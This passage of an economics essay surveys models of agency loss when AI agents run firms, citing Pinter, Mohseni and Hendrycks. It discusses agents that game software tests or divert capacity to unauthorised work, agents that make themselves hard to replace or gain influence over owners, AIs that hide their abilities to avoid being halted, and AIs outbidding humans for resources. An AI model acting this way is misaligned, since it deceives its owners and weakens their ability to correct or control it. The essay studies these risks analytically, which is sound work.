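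The threat of closure may not matter to an AI agent, unless its training has given it some stake in the firm's survival. It does matter to the agent's supplier, because a bankrupt firm stops paying. Lower profits still affect the owner's decisions just as they do in Schmidt's model. Suppose her agents waste a tenth of the firm's value, and checks costing 4 would prevent this. If the firm is worth 120, the checks save her 12, so she buys them. If it is worth 30, they save only 3, so she accepts the waste.

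*Competition, Contracts, and Innovation* (Metcalf and Simpson, 2009) offers a counterargument. It assumes that owners can motivate managers only with a fixed share of all profits. Suppose an improvement would add 10 to profit but take effort that the manager values at 5, so the manager needs a half share to make it. An owner already earning 100 would end up with half of 110, or 55, so she forgoes the improvement. An owner earning 4 would end up with half of 14, or 7, so she goes ahead. In the model, competition shrinks the gain from an improvement but also makes managers cheaper to motivate, and over a wide range of conditions it leads to more improvement overall. This could apply to an AI supplier that takes a share of its customers' profits, but it has little bearing on one that charges by the hour.

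The evidence on human managers mildly favours the view that competition helps keep agency loss small. *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?* (Cuñat and Guadalupe, 2005) studied British firms after the pound rose suddenly in 1996 and exposed some industries to more foreign competition than others. Where competition increased more, pay came to depend more on performance, especially for executives. *Does Product Market Competition Reduce Agency Costs?* (Jagannathan and Srinivasan, 2000) argues that managers with weak competitors are more tempted to keep spare cash and use it unproductively, and it reports indirect support. Neither result measures agency loss, and stronger pay incentives don't help an owner whose agent doesn't respond to pay.

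### When every firm has the same loss

Jensen and Meckling thought that competition would not eliminate agency costs. They pointed out that a firm stays in business if its competitors' agency costs are at least as high as its own. Alchian had similarly written that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

In the parts industry, the firm with an agency loss of 20 a year closes because others lose only 5. If every AI-run firm loses 20, the price settles at 9 instead of 7.50 and they all survive. Customers pay for most of this shared loss through the higher price, while each owner breaks even, as she would have if all the agents had been better.

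A common loss gives owners a strong reason to look for agents that lose less. An owner who found agents that lost only 5 could sell at 9 and make 15 a year until her rivals copied her. An AI supplier that could offer such agents would have plenty of customers. A common loss should therefore last only while nobody can reduce it, or while nobody who has reduced it can prove this to buyers.

Competition from human-run firms also limits a common loss, one that all the AI-run firms bear. The human-run parts firm spends 9 on each part, including fixed costs. If each AI-run firm's loss grew from 20 to 25 a year, the AI-run firms would need a price of 9.50, and human-run firms could undercut them. A common loss in this industry therefore can't stay above 20 a year, which is the cost advantage of faithful agents over people. This limit rises as AI improves. If faithful agents could supply a part for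 4, the common loss could reach 50 a year before human-run firms became competitive again, and customers would then pay no less than human-run firms would charge.

The fallback is therefore less fragile than it looks to a single owner. *F* falls to zero because her rivals' agents serve them well enough to undercut firms run by people. It stays at zero if only her own agents get worse, but if all the agents get worse, prices rise and running a firm with people becomes worthwhile again. This requires that people still know how to do the work. If they have lost so much skill that they need 10 for each part, the common loss can reach 30 a year instead of 20 before they return.

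### When AI losses would be common

Shared models are the most obvious cause. If most parts firms run on the same two or three AI models, a fault in one model can cost many firms a similar amount at the same time. Such a fault is also harder to see. An owner can often spot a bad manager by comparing the firm's results with those of similar firms, but that comparison won't reveal a fault the other firms share.

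Different models may also have similar faults. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the goals that developers give AI systems to contracts, which can never cover every situation. Every developer has this problem, so a firm that changes supplier might get a model with similar gaps. In experiments, AI agents have learned to cheat from one another, so firms' losses could become more similar even if the firms start with different agents.

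Competition limits many agency losses even when nobody can measure them. If one firm's agents negotiate slightly worse prices than its rivals' agents do, its profit falls, and the firm may close without anybody finding out why. But competition doesn't limit losses that leave current profit unchanged. An agent that makes itself difficult to replace doesn't reduce this year's profit, and neither does one that builds up influence over the owner's other decisions, which is closer to what Christiano feared. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which some machines make too many copies of themselves and buyers can't reliably tell them from good machines. As a result, prices in the model stop directing resources to what people want.

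### A model of agents that divert resources

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which every firm has the same agency problem. Many small, identical firms each own some AI capacity, which an AI agent controls. The agent puts part of this capacity into useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without writing the software the owner wanted. After the agent has decided, the owner hires people to work alongside the useful AI work she gets. An accident may then destroy part of what all the firms have produced, and it is more likely when agents across the economy divert more capacity.

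The agent values two things, the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until diverting one more unit would take as much from expected profit as it adds to the score:

*mR* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*).

*R* is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of income that firms expect to keep once they allow for the accident. On the right, *b* is the capacity diverted, *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to its score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly extra diversion becomes less rewarding.

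As agents divert more, *R* rises, which restrains them. With the parameters of Pinter's main illustration, an agent that diverts half of one firm's capacity raises *R* in that firm by 59%, because useful work there has become scarce. If the agents in all firms do the same, the firms also want fewer workers and wages fall by 13%. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable, so *R* ends up 74% higher than with no diversion. Pinter calls this restraint price discipline. It works even if no firm closes, but only if the agent cares about profit.

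The risk of an accident has the opposite effect. If agents elsewhere divert more, the accident becomes more likely and *m* falls, so useful work brings in less expected income. The agent's score keeps its full value, because a test it has passed still counts if the firm later loses its income. Each agent therefore diverts more, which raises the risk further. Pinter calls this aggregate-risk feedback. It would disappear if the accident reduced the agent's score in the same proportion as the firm's income.

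The two forces can balance at more than one level of diversion. In the main illustration, where the accident destroys 99% of output, there are three equilibria, or levels of diversion at which the agents' expectations about one another are correct. The table sets output without diversion at 100.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the accident | Output before any accident | Output people can expect to keep |
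|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 | 86 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 | 16 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 | 1 |

The firms and agents are the same in every row. Agents have good reason to do useful work when they expect little diversion, but not when they expect a lot. The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations moves agents toward one of the others. The result also depends on how much weight agents give their scores. If they gave them about 18% more, only the high-diversion outcome would remain, and if they gave them more than about 27% less, they would divert nothing.

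In Pinter's model, firms can't produce anything without useful AI work. The option of running a firm without AI is therefore worth nothing from the start, and a firm would tolerate losing up to the whole of *V*. Yet the agents divert 3% of capacity in one outcome and 87% in another. The worthlessness of this option makes large losses possible in the model, but their size depends on what the agents want and what they expect one another to do.

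Several of the model's assumptions make high diversion easier to sustain. Owners can't change supplier, and because all the firms are identical, none can use better agents to undercut the rest. In the main version, owners can't pay for checks either, although Pinter allows this in an extension. Other assumptions favour owners more. The agents always give some weight to profit, and the owners know what their agents want.

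### Low diversion, according to AI models

To get a sense of realistic values, Pinter asked versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok about an imaginary British economy with 10,000 identical software firms. Each model estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no risk of an accident, meaning an event that destroyed at least 5% of the economy's output. This measures how strongly agents value their scores. Each model also estimated how likely an accident would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep after one.

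With the models' central estimates, Pinter's equations give diversion of 1.01% to 6.63% of capacity and a 0.10% to 1.33% chance of an accident over the year. Each of the twelve cases has only one equilibrium. Aggregate-risk feedback adds little to diversion, at most 0.126 percentage points.

As Pinter says, low diversion is largely an input to the exercise, not a measurement of what AI agents do. The AI models supplied a low figure, and the equations added a little to it. The models also interpreted the question differently. Some counted only the manipulation of tests within a firm, while others counted actions that affect systems shared by many firms. Their agreement may also be weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts, since AI models learn from much of the same text.

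Among the models' less likely scenarios, however, two of the 36 imply a 68% and an 83% chance of an accident. Pinter also constructed a combination of values that has three equilibria, with each value inside the plausible range from one GPT assessment. The survey gives no probability for any of these cases. It suggests that diversion could be low for now, but it is weak evidence that diversion will stay low.

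Pinter leaves open whether firms' ability to switch AI suppliers would restrain diversion, and how much suppliers' shared weaknesses would add to the risk. One extension considers a supplier that steers the agents of many firms at once. Such a supplier would take into account that diversion lowers wages, which reduces the cost of diverting, and that it makes an accident more likely for all its customers, which is a reason to divert less. Either effect can be larger.

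With the survey's central estimates, the effect on wages is larger in all twelve cases. In the first Claude assessment, agents that act separately divert 2% of capacity. If four suppliers each steered a quarter of the firms, diversion would be about 10% under Pinter's condition. That figure assumes suppliers plan around the wages of a whole economy, which seems far-fetched at present, but it illustrates how concentrated control of AI agents could raise the loss at every firm even if the human-run fallback did not change.

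### Harm to people outside the firm

The owner's bound covers only her own losses. Suppose that diversion by her agents costs her 1 a year and raises the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points. If the accident would cost each of 1,000 firms, including hers, 50, the expected harm is 5 a year, of which she bears 0.005. She keeps the agents if her alternatives are worse than losing about 1 a year, even though the agents harm others about five times as much as they harm her.

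The balance between the two kinds of harm varies widely in Pinter's survey. In the first Claude assessment, diversion lowers output by about 0.2%, and the expected loss from an accident is about 0.02% of income. In the worst GPT scenario, diversion lowers output by 9%, and the expected loss from an accident is 58% of income. Each firm is too small to noticeably affect the chance of an accident, so an owner would not noticeably reduce this risk by dismissing her own agents.

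Competition can even increase the harm to outsiders while reducing the owner's loss. Suppose her agents have a 1% chance each year of doing 500 of damage to customers and suppliers, and checks costing 1 a year would prevent it. Limited liability means she can lose only the firm. If the firm is worth 120, the checks save her an expected 1.2 a year, and she pays for them. If competition has cut its value to 30, they save her only 0.3 a year, and she stops paying for them.

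An owner who kept paying for the checks out of conscience would need to charge an extra 0.10 per part. The firms that skipped them would have a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and they could undercut her during that time. Competition pushes out firms whose costs are high this year, and the damage from a future accident is not yet part of anyone's costs.

Perfect loyalty to the owner also doesn't protect anyone else. An agent that deceives customers or breaks into a rival's systems may raise the owner's profit, and then competition favours the firms that use it. The agents Pinter describes cause damage through unauthorised work, and Pinter cites as a warning a July 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. But an agent doing what its owner wanted could cause the same damage.

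Reducing this harm takes rules or agreements that cover many firms. In Pinter's basic model, owners install too much AI capacity because each ignores the effect on everyone else's risk. In one example, they choose a capacity of 1, when about 0.86 would be best for people overall. A tax on AI capacity could correct this, but it has to fall on the right industries. In Pinter's two-industry example, taxing one industry makes people better off, but taxing the other makes them worse off because reducing AI there leads agents in the first industry to divert more.

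Making all firms check their agents more carefully also has a drawback, and owners don't always check too little in the first place. When every firm checks more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Pinter finds a more reliable gain when all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checking. At first, they produce as much as before with less capacity, because their agents divert less of it. The chance of an accident then falls for everyone.

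## Bargaining models of what humans keep when AI stops needing them

Competition can ruin a human-run firm while people in general gain. When AI-run rivals push the parts firm below its exit threshold, its customers pay less for parts, and most people buy from far more industries than they work in. The owners could also recover their fallback by giving up AI together. Humans as a whole would be stuck only if some party refused to go along, could manage without everyone else, and wanted the land and energy everyone else lives on. That party could be AI systems with their own goals or the few people who control them. A fall in one firm's *F* doesn't show that any of these conditions hold, so the claim about humanity needs its own premises.

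It is also a more serious claim. An owner can close a hopeless firm, so her fallback is never worth less than zero, but people have no equivalent option because they need to eat.

### What a bargain guarantees

Economists often model two parties who gain from cooperating as bargainers who have to divide the gain. In John Nash's 1950 solution, they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Each party's gain is how much more it gets than at its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed.

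Suppose a fishing village and a port can earn 100 a year by sharing a harbour. Without a deal, the village would earn 36, as it did before the port existed, and the port would earn 40. The deal adds 24, which Nash's solution splits equally, so the village gets 48 and the port 52. Now suppose the port buys ships that could blockade the village, so the village would earn nothing without a deal. The deal now adds 60, and the village gets half of that, 30. The village signs willingly because 30 is better than nothing, and the port never carries out the blockade. But the village now earns less than the 36 it earned before the port existed.

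Weak bargaining power can leave the village with even less. In the version of the solution that allows for unequal bargaining power, a village with a tenth of the power gets a tenth of the 60. The theory guarantees the village only its disagreement point, which may be far below what it used to have.

### When exchange alone is enough

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two such parties. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, and some economists and heads of AI companies hope humans and AI will have one because they will need each other. Mohseni asks how long that need could keep humans above their pre-AI baseline. He uses the AI's preferences in the model to summarise what AI systems reliably do, without assuming anything about their inner lives.

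The two parties divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, which gives them a payoff of

1 − exp(−*sx*),

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their baseline is 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, and they then need only a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. If *s* is 4, they need a quarter.

The AI keeps 1 − *x*. If humans get at least *x̄*, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*), where *κ* is its capability. If they get less, it produces only a fraction *θ* of that amount. Mohseni calls *θ* the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without humans, to 1, where it loses no output by doing without them.

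Suppose for now that the AI gives human welfare no weight. If it took everything, it would produce *κθ*. If it left humans a share *x* of at least *x̄*, it would produce *κ*(1 − *x*). Leaving them a share therefore pays only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, and humans need more than 1/*s*. A share that suits both exists only if

*θ* < 1 − (the larger of *x̄* and 1/*s*).

If *s* is 4 and *x̄* is at most 1/4, exchange can keep humans above their baseline only while independence is below 3/4. The AI would give up as much as 40% of resources to keep human help at an independence of 0.6, but at most 20% at 0.8, which is less than the 25% humans need.

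The condition depends on how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people. Capability drops out because it multiplies what the AI produces with humans and without them by the same factor. Exchange can work at higher levels of AI independence if AI makes humans more productive. If *s* is 10, humans need only a tenth of the resources, and exchange can work until independence reaches 0.9. It can't work at 1, because anything the AI leaves to humans is then a pure loss to it.

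The condition follows from the set-up by simple algebra, and it would also hold under other bargaining solutions. The claim that independence will rise is an assumption. In Mohseni's account, AI would stop depending on humans once it could do all human work and robots could run the supply chain for computing. He accepts that this might never happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

### Bargaining power, threats and rival AIs

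Even when a suitable share exists, humans may not get it. Suppose *s* is still 4, *x̄* is 0.05, and independence is 0.2, so the AI depends heavily on humans. Suppose also that humans would lose half their baseline payoff if talks failed. With equal bargaining power, Nash's solution gives humans 35% of resources and a payoff 19% above their baseline. If the AI has 85% of the bargaining power, humans get about 18% of resources and a payoff 17% below their baseline. As the AI's share of the power approaches 100%, their payoff falls toward their disagreement point, half the baseline.

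Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 62% of the combinations satisfy the condition for exchange, but humans stay above their baseline through exchange in only 37%, because of the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters, so they don't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Humans might also be able to threaten the AI. If they could destroy a fraction *γ* of its full output when a deal fails, it will leave them up to 1 − *θ* + *γ* of resources. A fully independent AI would then leave them a quarter of resources only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. Being able to destroy 30 units of output would protect humans well against an AI that can produce 100, but hardly at all against one that can produce 10,000. Mohseni assumes that the damage humans can do won't keep pace with AI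 output. He also points out that an arrangement sustained only by threats isn't a mutualism, since the AI would do better if there were no humans.

Competition among AIs helps humans up to a point. Suppose several AIs bid for human cooperation and only one can have it. Each raises its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when the human share reaches 1 − *θ*. At an independence of 0.6, humans get 40%, however badly they negotiate. At 0.9 they get 10%, which is still too little, and adding more bidders doesn't change that. AIs that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, may not bid against each other at all. The parts firm's owner is in a stronger position when she makes AI suppliers compete for her business, because she has money they want, while the cooperation humans are selling here is losing its value.

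Humans also have to avoid undercutting one another. If an AI can buy the same input from several similar groups, they bid the price down until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the input. Agreements to hold out are hard to keep, as are agreements among firms to automate less. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a bargain between a firm and its own workers helps more, but it ends excessive automation only if laid-off workers lose no income.

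### How much alignment would have to replace exchange

An AI might leave humans enough because it gives their welfare some weight. In Mohseni's model this weight is its alignment, *α*, which runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's own output gets the remaining weight, 1 − *α*. Take a fully independent AI and keep *s* at 4. By leaving humans the quarter they need, it gives up *κ*/4 of its own output, and they get a payoff of 0.63. It will do so only if

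0.63 × *α* ≥ (1 − *α*) × *κ*/4.

The table shows the minimum alignment that satisfies this condition, and the higher level humans need if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power.

| Capability *κ* | Least alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

An alignment of 0.9 has no meaning by itself, because the number depends on the units of the two payoffs. The upward trend holds in any units, but it depends on the assumption that as AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to what the unit is worth to humans. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. With this premise, 42% of the 16,384 combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, and none did when he dropped it and solved the model again.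 The premise contributes more to the bleak outlook than anything else in the model, and the evidence for it is indirect. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but that doesn't show that AI systems will have open-ended goals.

Training might also make an AI care about a measure of human welfare instead of welfare itself. If the measure reflects only half of any change in welfare, a nominal alignment of 0.9 works like one of 0.82. Competition from variants that keep more for themselves could also erode whatever alignment AI systems start with.

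Some people may also need more alignment than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control something that AI can't do without, such as computing. They stay above their baseline, even with an AI that cares nothing for them, until its independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when independence is 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. If they matched the 5% in both respects, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

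### Comparative advantage and wages

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful about work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200. The patient should still see the human, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. In economists' terms, the human has a comparative advantage in medicine.

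The argument works because computing power is limited and people don't need any to do their jobs. Smith argues that it still holds if computing gets cheaper, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable things for AI to do, so using AI for a doctor's appointment means giving up more than ever.

In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means that *θ* is below 1. For humans to stay above their baseline, what they add must also be worth more than the share they need. Barnett (2025) makes the same point about pay in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Trade leaves both sides better off than they would be without it, but wages can still be too low to buy food.

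Growth models give a better idea of where wages might settle. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. No worker can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace her, so wages eventually stop rising with output. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the world's computers in the long run. Eight billion brains come to about 10²⁸, so labour's share of income would be close to zero.

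Workers can still earn good wages even if those wages are a tiny share of a vast economy. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. In his thought experiment, which resembles the human-run fallback, a cross-section of workers sets up a zone without AI and works as people did before, so they produce as much as before. If that output were worth more than their total pay outside the zone, moving them into it would raise the economy's total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its workers efficiently. Their total pay outside must therefore be at least as high as it was before AI, although some kinds of worker may lose while others gain. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if the zone also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for that resource.

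*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) seems to contradict this, because wages in its model collapse when machines can do everything. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. If automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. If some tasks always remain for people, wages can rise indefinitely, as long as investment keeps up with automation.

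The two models are easier to reconcile than they look because they start from different levels of automation. Restrepo's workers begin with no machines that can replace them, whereas Korinek and Suh's begin with machines doing about 61% of tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, full automation cuts the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5 and raises the rent on a unit of machinery from about 0.16 to 0.5. Workers who went back to the old methods would have to pay the new rent for their machines, which would also leave them with 0.5. They would earn the same with no machines at all, so Restrepo's guarantee holds, but the guaranteed income is much lower than what they earned before full automation.

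### Losing the fallback without a fight

Those workers have lost most of their fallback, although nobody has harmed them or taken anything they own. Competition for land can have the same effect. Suppose a community lives without AI on rented land, produces 100 a year, pays 20 in rent and keeps 80. If data-centre operators will pay 70 for the land, the rent rises to 70 and the community keeps 30. The parts firm lost its fallback because rivals lowered the price of what it sold, whereas the community loses its fallback because the operators raise the price of something it needs. In Mohseni's terms, humans now have a large cost of conflict, even though there has been no conflict, because they would fall far below their baseline if they stopped cooperating with AI.

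Smith made an exception for the case where computing is limited mainly by energy, which people need too. It could then be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI. He compares people to horses, whose comparative advantage in pulling things didn't save them from being replaced by motor vehicles. Feed was getting cheaper, but stables took up urban land and caring for horses took up human time, and owners could use both more profitably. People have faced a milder form of this competition along the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and nearby households have sometimes gone short.

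Smith doubted that AI would lead to this outcome. Chip factories cost more and more to build, even though energy prices have changed little, so computing seems to have bottlenecks other than energy. He also expected governments to step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he presented it as a case for legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use.

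Barnett is more pessimistic, at least about the long run. Economists often assume that output depends on labour, capital and land, each raised to a power, with the three powers summing to 1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour and capital by some factor while land stays fixed, the wage falls by that factor raised to land's power. With a power of 0.1, a thousandfold increase halves the wage, unless technology improves enough to double output in the meantime. Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for years, but expects them to fall eventually because innovation has physical limits. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they give a scarce input such as minerals the same power of 0.1. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

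Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. The economist Seth Benzell, discussing Restrepo's chapter in the newsletter Empiricrafting, sees a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AI can do all human work. Such wide disagreement among informed people suggests that the models leave the question open.

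Cheaper production doesn't necessarily raise rents. Song (2026) shows in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose that making these goods uses 40 of an economy's 100 units of basic resources, and that rents are proportional to the other 60. If the goods become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, production uses only 20 units, and rents rise by a third. If people buy twenty times as many, production uses 80, and rents fall by two thirds. This is a good reason not to assume that automation makes land expensive. But production in Song's model uses no land, so the model leaves out the competition Smith and Barnett worry about, in which people bid against data centres for land.

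### Whether people would keep enough anyway

An AI that has no use for people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep their baseline, because they would lose nothing if talks failed. The mutualism would end, but nobody would be worse off than before AI. But he argues that an AI with insatiable goals will want the resources humans use and can outbid them without attacking anyone. That is true of such an AI, but applying it to real AI systems again requires assuming that they will have insatiable goals.

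Growth might also reduce the share of the economy needed to support people. If the economy grew a thousandfold, everybody could live as they do now on a tiny share of it. Mohseni answers that an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to give up even that share. This follows from the model if the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it. But growth matters if the AI cares a little. If human productivity rises in step with AI capability in his model, the alignment that humans need levels off at about 0.73 instead of approaching 1. Mohseni doubts that productivity would keep rising, because technology can only reduce people's need for land, food and energy so far.

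But people may want more than food and comfort. If they also value being able to correct AI systems, an AI has to accept correction to satisfy them, which interferes with its own goals. Mohseni shows that this requires some alignment even if the AI's goals are modest. The more effective human oversight is, the more aligned an AI must be to accept it.

Falling wages matter less to people who have other income. In *Life after work*, published by the company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but most people much richer, because people also earn money from investments. Restrepo adds that even without any income from computing, wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would together be higher than before. The community that rents its land loses 50 a year when data centres arrive, but it would keep the whole 100 if it owned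 the land.

This is the strongest objection, as long as people own enough. In Song's model, a person's share of a scarce good is a weighted average of her share of other purchasing power and her share of the good's ownership. With equal weights, someone with 1% of the other purchasing power and no land gets to use 0.5% of the land. A country could have rising total income and a large class of tenants whom AI has priced out. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns.

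All of these incomes depend on somebody enforcing property rights. Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on retirement income from what they own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have since proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that the AIs would benefit from continued trade. Their proposal does not cover the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans.

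Mohseni replies that an AI will respect such rights only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. As it becomes independent, it gains less from trade with humans, so the deterrent has to be enforcement. If humans can no longer enforce the law, another AI or a constraint built into the first one has to do it, and the outcome depends on whether the enforcer is aligned. If AI remains a tool, the same question applies to the people who control it. Mohseni's argument about who enforces the law doesn't depend on insatiable goals, but it does depend on humans losing the power to enforce it, which his model assumes and does not explain. While an AI depends on power stations and chip factories under human control, humans can hold it to a contract much as they can a company.

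An AI that will be stronger later can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so humans may prefer to halt its development even when both sides would gain from continuing under a binding promise. To halt it in time, they have to recognise how capable it is. But if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development, since such commitments will be harder to get once AI has more bargaining power.

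## The argument that natural selection favours AI-run organisations

In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI's goals and its independence from people are given. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would shape both, much as natural selection shapes animals. Alchian had already compared markets with evolution to explain which firms survive. Hendrycks extended the comparison to the AI systems inside the firms and concluded that the most influential of them would probably be selfish. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help its own kind to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

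### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks made the case in prose, but it can be set out in steps:

1. Natural selection operates in any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and whose variants spread at different rates.
2. AI systems, and the firms that use them, meet all three conditions.
3. Firms and countries that resist handing decisions to capable AI agents lose out to those that don't.
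4. Among AI agents, those that promote their own spread become more common, even when this harms people.
5. Therefore, unless something counteracts selection, AI agents will run most organisations, and the agents that do so will tend to be selfish.

The three conditions in the first premise come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and they don't require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft made its Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but people still left it for faster and safer browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft survived by copying its rival, and its replacement browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. A method can therefore disappear while the firm that used it survives.

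AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies give them different goals and restrictions, developers build new systems from the designs and data of old ones, and buyers adopt some far more than others. Firms fit less well because they grow and close but don't reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if nothing in it reproduces. If that is right, parts firms meet the conditions too, because they differ in how much they delegate to AI, they mostly keep their ways of working from year to year, and some grow faster than others.

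For the third premise, Hendrycks describes how a firm might gradually give up oversight of an AI. People check its work carefully at first. After months without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money, and then gives the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do this "will simply be outcompeted". His claim applies only if the AI is highly skilled, and he doesn't estimate how large its advantage would have to be.

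Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with several examples. Owners will more often remove an agent that is easy to switch off than one whose removal would disrupt the firm's daily work. An agent that only appears useful can win customers just as well as one that is useful. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. He also expects selection to be fast, because many generations of AI systems could pass in the time it takes to raise a child.

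### The Price equation

Hendrycks justifies Lewontin's conditions by the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population. If each member keeps its trait from one period to the next, it is

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which a member grows over the period, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to grow faster.

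Let *z* be 1 for an AI-run firm and 0 for a human-run firm. If each firm is weighted by its sales, the average of *z* is *p*, AI-run firms' share of the industry's sales, and the covariance between *z* and the growth factor is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between the two groups' growth factors. Suppose AI-run firms start with a tenth of sales and grow by 20% a year, while human-run firms stay the same size. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average growth factor is 1.02. Dividing the first by the second shows that the AI-run share rises by about 1.8 percentage points in the first year, to 11.8%. At the same growth rates, it reaches about half after 12 years and about 90% after 24.

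The human-run firms in the example sell as much after 24 years as they did at the start. Their share has fallen only because the industry has grown, and an owner's option of running a firm without AI could be as good as ever. If the industry's total sales never grew, the same shares would require human-run firms to lose about 2% of their sales in the first year and nearly 90% over the whole period. The equation tracks only shares, so it gives the same result in both cases. For the option to collapse, AI-run firms have to take customers or profit from human-run ones, and growing faster doesn't guarantee that.

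Firms can also change how they operate, as Microsoft did. The full equation has a second term for this, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*, where E is the average over the population and Δ*z* is the change in a member's own trait. If owners of a twentieth of the human-run firms convert to AI each year, this adds about 4.4 percentage points to the AI-run share in the first year, more than twice as much as faster growth does, without any firm closing. Some of those owners may have converted because the option of running without AI was failing, and others because AI looked profitable, so the spread of AI-run firms is weak evidence that this option has become worthless.

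The equation is true by definition of any population, so it doesn't show which firms will grow faster. It also doesn't show who or what makes them grow, and most of the dispute about Hendrycks's argument is over that question.

### Selection among firms and selection among AI systems

Premise 3 is about selection among firms, and premise 4 is about selection among AI systems. Hendrycks treats them as parts of one process, in which competition leads people to give up control and makes the AIs more selfish. But the two kinds of selection affect different terms of the owner's inequality.

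Selection among firms can lower *F*, the worth of running the parts firm with people. If *V*, the worth of the AI-run firm before agency loss, does not fall, a lower *F* raises the limit on tolerated agency loss without making the agents any worse.

Selection among AI systems can change the agency loss itself. Suppose half of all parts firms have agents that cause a loss of 5 and are easy to replace, while the other half have agents that cause a loss of 10 and have made themselves hard to replace. Each year owners replace 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, choosing new agents in the same proportions as those that remain. The average loss rises from 7.5 to 7.7 after one year and to 9.2 after ten. If owners could tell which agents caused the larger loss, and each year replaced 20% of those and 5% of the others, the average would fall to 5.8 after ten years. The fourth premise is in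 effect that more harmful agents tend to spread more.

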